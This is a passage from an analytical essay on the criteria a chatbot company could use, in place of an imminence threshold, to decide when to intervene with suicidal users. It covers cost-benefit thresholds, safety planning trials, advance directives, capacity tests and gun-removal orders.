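The larger drawback is that asking about suicidal thoughts is a mild step only if the response to a yes is also mild. If a yes automatically led to a call to the police, users would soon learn to say no, and the question would stop working for the people who most needed it. This could happen even with a gentler response. In the third week, Neil is already worried about being a burden to his sister, so if he thinks an honest answer will send her a message, he has a strong reason to say he's just tired. He is much more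 likely to tell the truth if the assistant can truthfully promise that a yes will lead first to more conversation.

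## What criteria could do better than imminence?

One threshold can't suit both asking someone how they are coping, which takes a few seconds, and a police visit, which can end with the person in a locked ward. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and they have a simple formula for it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the classic version to Pauker and Kassirer.

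### A separate threshold for each intervention

Let p be the probability that a user is in serious danger. If the danger is real, intervening gains B. If it isn't, intervening costs C. A company should act when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

This rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

For example, if a justified alert does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the company should send it whenever the chance of danger is above one in ten. The formula doesn't include how soon the harm would come.

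B is easy to overestimate because interventions often fail. If L is the severity of the harm and the intervention prevents a share e of such harms, then B is e × L minus C, since the intervention's own harm also falls on a person in real danger. With that value for B, the formula simplifies to C ÷ (e × L). Djulbegovic and colleagues give a threshold of the same form for preventive treatment, which is the harm the treatment does divided by the proportion of the risk it removes.

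The table uses invented figures. One unit is the irritation of an unneeded helpline message, and a serious suicide attempt counts as 1,000,000 units.

| Intervention | Cost (C) | Share of attempts it prevents (e) | Net gain if justified (B) | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 1 | 0.1% | 999 | 0.1% |
| Alert to a chosen contact | 500 | 5% | 49,500 | 1% |
| Police visit | 20,000 | 20% | 180,000 | 10% |

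These figures are based on the assumption that one suicide attempt is as bad as 50 needless police visits. Someone who has had armed officers at the door might rate a visit as twice as bad, which would raise the police threshold to 20%.

The detector in the middle row of the earlier false-alarm table raised 125 false alerts for each true one, so about 0.8% of the people it flagged were in danger. By these figures, that share is high enough to justify a helpline message, slightly too low to justify alerting a contact, and far too low to justify a police visit. The very good reviewers in that example raised the share to about 12.5%, which would be enough for a police visit. But if police visits prevent only a tenth of attempts instead of a fifth, the threshold is again 20% and the company shouldn't call the police. Nobody seems to have measured how many attempts such visits prevent, so a company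 that sets a threshold for them has to guess the most important number.

Researchers have better figures for milder forms of help. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, estimates how accurate a prediction model must be to be worth using in American primary care. Safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be worth the cost if at least 0.8% of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide, or 0.07% to die by it, according to *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figures were 1.7% and 0.2%.

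The prediction algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed would easily meet those thresholds. About 6% of the patients they flagged died by suicide within a year, though those patients were probably at higher risk than most people who see a family doctor. Ross and colleagues also weighed health benefits only against health spending, whereas a chatbot company would have to count the loss of privacy too.

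The main objection to the formula is that it can justify almost any intervention if the harm it might prevent is bad enough. If a suicide attempt counted as 10 million units, the police threshold would drop to 1%, and a company could send officers to 99 people who didn't need them for each one who did. Most people think they have a right not to be detained on a 1% chance, however terrible the outcome. Coercive steps therefore need a minimum probability set independently of the formula, like the one courts set when they require clear and convincing evidence. The formula also counts only the harm a visit does to the person visited, and leaves out everyone who hears about it and stops telling the chatbot anything.

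### When is it worth waiting?

A company that isn't sure about a user can also wait and see what the user says next. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, delay has a special value when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting. A police visit meets the first two conditions, because the company can't be sure the danger is real and can't undo the visit. The third depends on whether the user comes back.

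Suppose there is a 20% chance that a user is in danger. Using the table's figures, a police visit now has an expected value of 20,000 units (0.2 × 180,000, minus 0.8 × 20,000). If the company waits and learns the truth in time, it will send the police only if the danger is real, which has an expected value of 36,000 units (0.2 × 180,000). Otherwise, waiting gains nothing. Waiting is therefore better when the chance of learning the truth in time is above 56%.

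A clinic can book an appointment for Thursday and phone the patient if he doesn't turn up. If that gives it a 90% chance of finding out in time, waiting is worth 32,400 units, so the clinic should wait. An assistant can't count on the user returning. If that lowers the chance to 40%, waiting is worth only 14,400 units, and the same evidence would justify acting now.

The same calculation gives a very different result for a helpline message. Waiting is better only if the chance of learning the truth in time is above 99.6%, because a needless message does so little harm. A needless direct question does even less harm, and asking is the quickest way to learn more, so a company gains nothing by delaying it.

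The example makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes the company will learn the truth, but the user may come back and say he's fine. It also treats the user's chance of returning as fixed, when it can change with his condition. Neil, the invented user with the dog, chats with his assistant most evenings, so in the second week it is reasonable to expect another conversation. In the sixth week he thanks the assistant for its company, which sounds like a goodbye, so nobody should rely on him returning.

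An imminence threshold often identifies cases where waiting is a mistake, because a harm that is hours away usually leaves no second chance to act. But the last chance can come long before the harm, as it did in June 2025, when OpenAI was about to ban the future Tumbler Ridge attacker. For the same reason, *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for dropping the imminence requirement in self-defence law. Others would keep imminence as one piece of evidence about whether force is necessary. That seems right for a chatbot company too, because the timing of a threat is some evidence of how many chances are left.

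### Judging change and foreseeable triggers

The formula needs a probability, and clinicians are bad at estimating the probability of suicide. Some psychiatrists think they should stop trying. Pisani, Murrie and Silverman (2015), in *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation*, would replace the usual "low, moderate or high" with four judgements:

- **Risk status** is how the person's risk compares with that of a particular group, such as other outpatients.
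- **Risk state** is how it compares with the same person's risk at other times.
- **Available resources** are the people and services the person could turn to in a crisis.
- **Foreseeable changes** are events that could quickly make things worse.

Their teaching example is Mr Colban, who is 54 and whose marriage has been in trouble since he discovered his wife's affair. His family doctor sends him to a psychiatric emergency department after he reports frequent thoughts of being better off dead. A trainee, Dr Lang, concludes that the risk is "low-moderate" and plans to send him home with an outpatient appointment and crisis numbers. Dr Lang admits to his supervisor that he worries Mr Colban might kill himself someday but sees no immediate risk.

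The supervisor asks Lang what could change, rather than asking for a better forecast. Lang says that Colban's wife might leave him or he might find out that the affair is continuing. She adds that it would be worrying if he began talking about suicide while drunk. The team makes a plan with the couple for each of these events and tells the outpatient clinic. It also names two people Colban can rely on, his wife and his family doctor. The supervisor says that if they can't name at least two solid resources for a patient, they may need to reconsider sending him home.

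Pisani and colleagues' approach handles future risk much better than an imminence threshold does. In the earlier example, a man says he will end his life after his mother dies. Pisani and colleagues would treat her death as a foreseeable change, so he and his doctor can agree now on who will stay with him the week she dies.

Pisani and colleagues also describe how clinicians "back in" to a risk level. They first decide whether to admit the patient or send him home, then choose the label that justifies that decision. The Washington staff who began treating ordinary cases as emergencies after a court ruling seem to have used "imminent" in much the same way.

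The main objection is that nobody has shown that the method prevents suicides. Pisani and colleagues expect clinicians to agree more often when they compare a patient with a known group, but say this still needs testing. *The implementation of a zero-suicide framework*, about a child and youth service in Australia that adopted the method, states that alternatives to risk categories "lack an evidence base". Clinicians also find it hard to stop using those categories. An audit at a regional mental health service, *Compliance with the Zero Suicide Initiative by Mental Health Clinicians*, found that one specialist team completed the new formulations very well and the other teams only partly, and that all of them still rated risk as low, medium or high.

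Some of this would transfer well to an assistant with a memory. Like a threat assessor, it could compare how a user writes this week with how he wrote last month, which an emergency doctor can't do with a stranger. An assistant would be worse at judging resources. Dr Lang could talk to Mrs Colban, but an assistant knows only what the user tells it, and Neil makes his sister sound like someone he is harming. It would have to ask him who he could call at a bad moment and what might make things harder in the next month. No trial seems to have tested a chatbot that uses this method.

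### Offering help without predicting

Another approach is to help everyone who reports suicidal thoughts, without trying to predict who will act on them. NICE recommends something like this for England, and safety planning is the best-studied kind of help. In the most widely used version, developed by Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, the person and a clinician write down, in the person's own words, the signs that a crisis is starting, what helps, who to call, and how to make the home safer.

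Neil's plan might list cancelling on friends as a warning sign and walking the dog as what helps most. Writing the plan would also reveal that he is about to give the dog away.

The best-known study of safety planning, published in 2018, covered 1,640 patients who came to nine emergency departments for US military veterans over a suicide-related concern and did not need to be admitted. Five of the departments gave patients a safety plan and at least two follow-up calls, while the other four gave their usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of patients who got the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the others, a difference of about one patient in 44. Patients who got the plan and calls also had twice the odds of attending a mental health appointment.

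*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes this as a randomised trial, but the researchers compared different hospitals, which may have differed in other ways. The same article reports firmer support for safety planning. A combined analysis of studies in adults found 43% less suicidal behaviour with safety planning. In a trial across eight emergency departments, more screening and safety planning led to 43% fewer suicides and suicide-related visits. *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2017) reports a smaller effect from a programme of screening, safety planning and phone calls, with about 20% fewer patients attempting suicide than under usual care.

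The most rigorous recent evidence comes from two American jails. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent in the past month. Half were to make a safety plan in jail and then get four to eight calls from the same clinician over six months. Both groups were monitored for a year and referred for emergency help if they needed it. Among the 655 people released into the community, those with a plan had 42% fewer "suicide events", which included attempts, preparations, deaths and related hospital stays, and 55% fewer attempts.

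Yet people with a plan were no less likely to have at least one event: about 55% did, compared with 53% of those without. The difference in the number of events came mainly from people who had many. Only 3.5% of people with a plan had ten or more, compared with 8.6% of those without. Safety planning may therefore do more to stop crises from recurring than to prevent the next one. Three people died by suicide during the year, too few to show whether the plans saved lives.

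The main objection to relying on safety plans is the weak evidence that they work for teenagers. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or returns to hospital. The studies were small, with between 36 and 250 participants, and all had a moderate or high risk of bias, so a real benefit could have gone undetected. But chatbots talk to many teenagers, and a company can't assume that what works for a 47-year-old veteran will work for them.

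People will also use safety plans made without a clinician in the room. Gorka, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*, randomly assigned 51 teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts to make a crisis plan by text chat, make one in person, or write a safety plan alone online. Two weeks later, about 40% no longer reported suicidal thoughts, with no difference between the groups. Those who had used text chat were more likely to use their plans than those who had met someone in person, according to Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026). The trial can't show whether any of the plans helped, because each group had only about 17 teenagers and every group made a plan. It tested text as a format and doesn't establish that an AI could run the session.

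Apps have not been shown to help either. *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults* compared a safety plan alone with a plan supported by an app. At six months, two people with only the plan and nobody with the app reported suicidal behaviour. That difference could easily be chance, since at four months it was one person with only the plan and two with the app. Participants who opened their plan more often had a larger fall in suicidal thoughts, but people who were recovering may have been more willing to open it. *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* calls the evidence for plans in mobile apps "still limited".

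A chatbot could easily help write a safety plan. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest that it offer to draw one up with users who are open to it, or rehearse a call to a crisis line. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 isn't a safety plan. They also describe what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which the first helper puts the person directly in touch with the next one, but they leave open whether a chatbot could do this. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found that warm handoffs worked better than electronic referrals. Staying in the conversation while someone dials may be the closest a chatbot can get to one.

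Chatbots currently leave out an important part of the plan, which is making dangerous items at home harder to reach. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, reviewed 29 papers and found no chatbot that suggested this unprompted. A friend or relative can often help by keeping such items for a while, as when Mr Colban agreed to let a relative keep his gun. This doesn't require anyone to know when a crisis will come, and it still helps during a quick crisis that nobody else would see.

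Follow-up is harder for an assistant to copy. In nearly all the successful studies a person phoned the participants, often several times, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the calls and how much from the plan. An assistant that writes an excellent plan but never hears from the user again might provide much less than half the benefit. It could ask about the plan the next time the user opens the app, but someone who has got worse may not open it. Most papers in the review by Kelly and colleagues only checked what chatbots said, and the reviewers call for studies that follow people over time. No trial seems to have tested whether safety planning with a chatbot reduces suicide attempts.

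### Consent given in advance

Some of the harm of an intervention comes from acting against a person's wishes, and a company could avoid part of that harm by asking people in advance what they want. A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which someone who is well sets out what should happen if they become ill. It might name a preferred hospital, refuse a drug that caused bad side effects, or give a brother the right to be told. Some people also ask others to override whatever they say in a crisis. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast.

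In the formula, consent lowers C. If a user's advance permission cuts the harm from an alert from 500 units to 100, the threshold for sending it falls from 1% to 0.2%. The company can then act on weaker evidence without treating the user worse.

Trials of these directives have had mixed results. In France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues studied 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related illness who had recently had a compulsory admission. Trained peers who had experienced mental illness themselves helped half of them write a directive. Over the next year, 27% of that group had another compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the others. An earlier English trial with 569 patients tested a similar document, which patients agreed with their clinical team, and found no clear effect on compulsory admissions. Many clinicians in the English trial had not taken the planning meetings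 seriously, which may explain the difference.

The main objection to following such a directive is that people change their minds. A woman who asked in March for her sister to be told about a crisis may insist in June that her sister not be told. She may be refusing because she is ill, which is the situation the directive was meant for, or because her sister has since become cruel to her. A clinician who knows her can try to find out which, but a company reviewer who reads one conversation could easily get it wrong.

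Trusted Contact is the closest thing ChatGPT offers to a Ulysses contract, but it isn't one because the user can remove the contact at any time. In OpenAI's announcement, the head of the American Psychological Association argued that choosing someone in advance can make it easier to reach out. A company could also let users choose their own warning signs. For example, Neil might have written in a better month that when he starts avoiding his sister, the assistant should ask him directly about suicide. No general list would describe his pattern as well as he could, and he would find it hard to dismiss a sign he had picked himself as an algorithm's mistake.

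The people who most need such an arrangement may never set it up, so it can't be the only criterion. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any results on whether its alerts help, and no trial has tested advance directives with a chatbot.

### Capacity to decide

The psychiatrist George Szmukler has argued for decades that danger is the wrong test for involuntary commitment. If a man with heart disease refuses an operation that would save his life, doctors have to respect his decision, as long as he has the capacity to make it. Szmukler and his colleagues would apply that rule to everyone, whether the illness is physical or mental. Doctors could treat someone without consent only if the person lacked the capacity to decide and the treatment was in their best interests.

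Northern Ireland built its Mental Capacity Act of 2016 on this idea. Someone lacks capacity under the Act if they can't understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up or communicate a decision. Before detaining a person who lacks capacity, staff must show that leaving them free would create a risk of serious harm and that detention is proportionate to that risk. The harm doesn't need to be imminent. There is little evidence on how the Act works in practice, because ministers have brought only part of it into force and the older mental health law still operates alongside it.

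Clinicians can judge capacity without forecasting anything, which gives it a clear advantage over imminence. They can ask a patient to explain the choice and its consequences. In research on psychiatric inpatients in London, trained interviewers agreed closely about who had capacity. A capacity standard is also fairer than a deterioration standard, which lets a state detain someone for getting worse even if he understands the decline and has good reasons for refusing treatment.

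But some suicidal people would pass the test. The man who plans to die after his mother does may fully understand his choice and have thought about it for years. Under a strict capacity rule, nobody could detain him, even on the night he planned to kill himself. Some people accept that conclusion. Others reply that despair distorts how a person weighs the future, so he probably lacks capacity even if he sounds lucid. That may often be true, but it risks leading doctors to treat every wish to die as proof of incapacity without applying the test. A capacity test also doesn't help decide whether to intervene when a person fully understands that he is planning to shoot someone.

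An assistant would be a poor judge of capacity. It can't see whether a user is drunk, and a fluent message may have taken an hour to write. Capacity is more useful for deciding how much weight to give a refusal. If a user calmly explains that a helpline treated her badly last year, the assistant should accept that and suggest something else. If she hasn't slept for three nights and believes that the helpline staff are spies, her refusal is weaker evidence of what she wants. Nobody appears to have tested a chatbot that uses capacity as its criterion.

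### Orders that remove guns

More than 20 US states let a judge order the temporary removal of guns from someone who is dangerous to themselves or others. These orders, often known as red flag orders, take away property and leave the person at home. They also show how a law can use imminence for one step and drop it for the next. California has three kinds:

| Order | Who is heard first | How soon must the danger be? | Length |
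|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Only the police officer who asks for it | Immediate and present | 21 days |
| Temporary order | Only the person who applies for it | In the near future | 21 days |
| Order after a hearing | Both sides | No time limit | One to five years |

The time standard for taking away someone's guns gets looser as the procedure gets fairer. A judge who has heard from only one side needs urgency to justify not waiting for the other. After a hearing, the judge no longer needs that justification and can consider a danger that is months away. California's 1967 commitment law did the opposite with suicidal patients, requiring imminent danger only when staff wanted to hold them for longer. The difference makes sense, because a longer hold in hospital restricts a person much more than a longer wait for their guns.

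Jeffrey Swanson, a sociologist at Duke University, and his colleagues estimated that these orders prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 issued in Connecticut. Later estimates for other states were in roughly the same range. Even by these encouraging figures, at least nine in ten orders don't prevent a suicide. Few people would accept that rate for detention, but losing one's guns for a year is surely less than a twentieth as bad as dying, so by the formula the orders are worthwhile.

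Swanson's team used a model to produce the estimates. They counted the suicides among people whose guns the police had removed, then calculated how many more there would have been if those people had kept them. They had no comparison group of similar people who kept their guns. Police in Connecticut also took many of these people to hospital, so treatment may have prevented some of the suicides. Gun owners object that the state is taking lawful property from someone who has committed no crime, sometimes before that person has had a chance to speak.

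AI companies generally can't apply for such an order, because state laws reserve that for the police, relatives and, in some places, doctors, teachers or employers. An assistant could tell a worried relative that the orders exist and how to ask for one. A report to the police could also lead to an order, which would give officers a way to respond to someone who is dangerous but not about to act. No trial has tested either use.

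A company could use the same structure for its own referrals. If a reviewer wants to call the police within minutes, based on one conversation and before anyone has spoken to the user, the danger should have to be immediate. If staff have taken several days, consulted a threat assessment expert and given the user a chance to explain, they could refer a grave and credible threat even if it doesn't specify a date.
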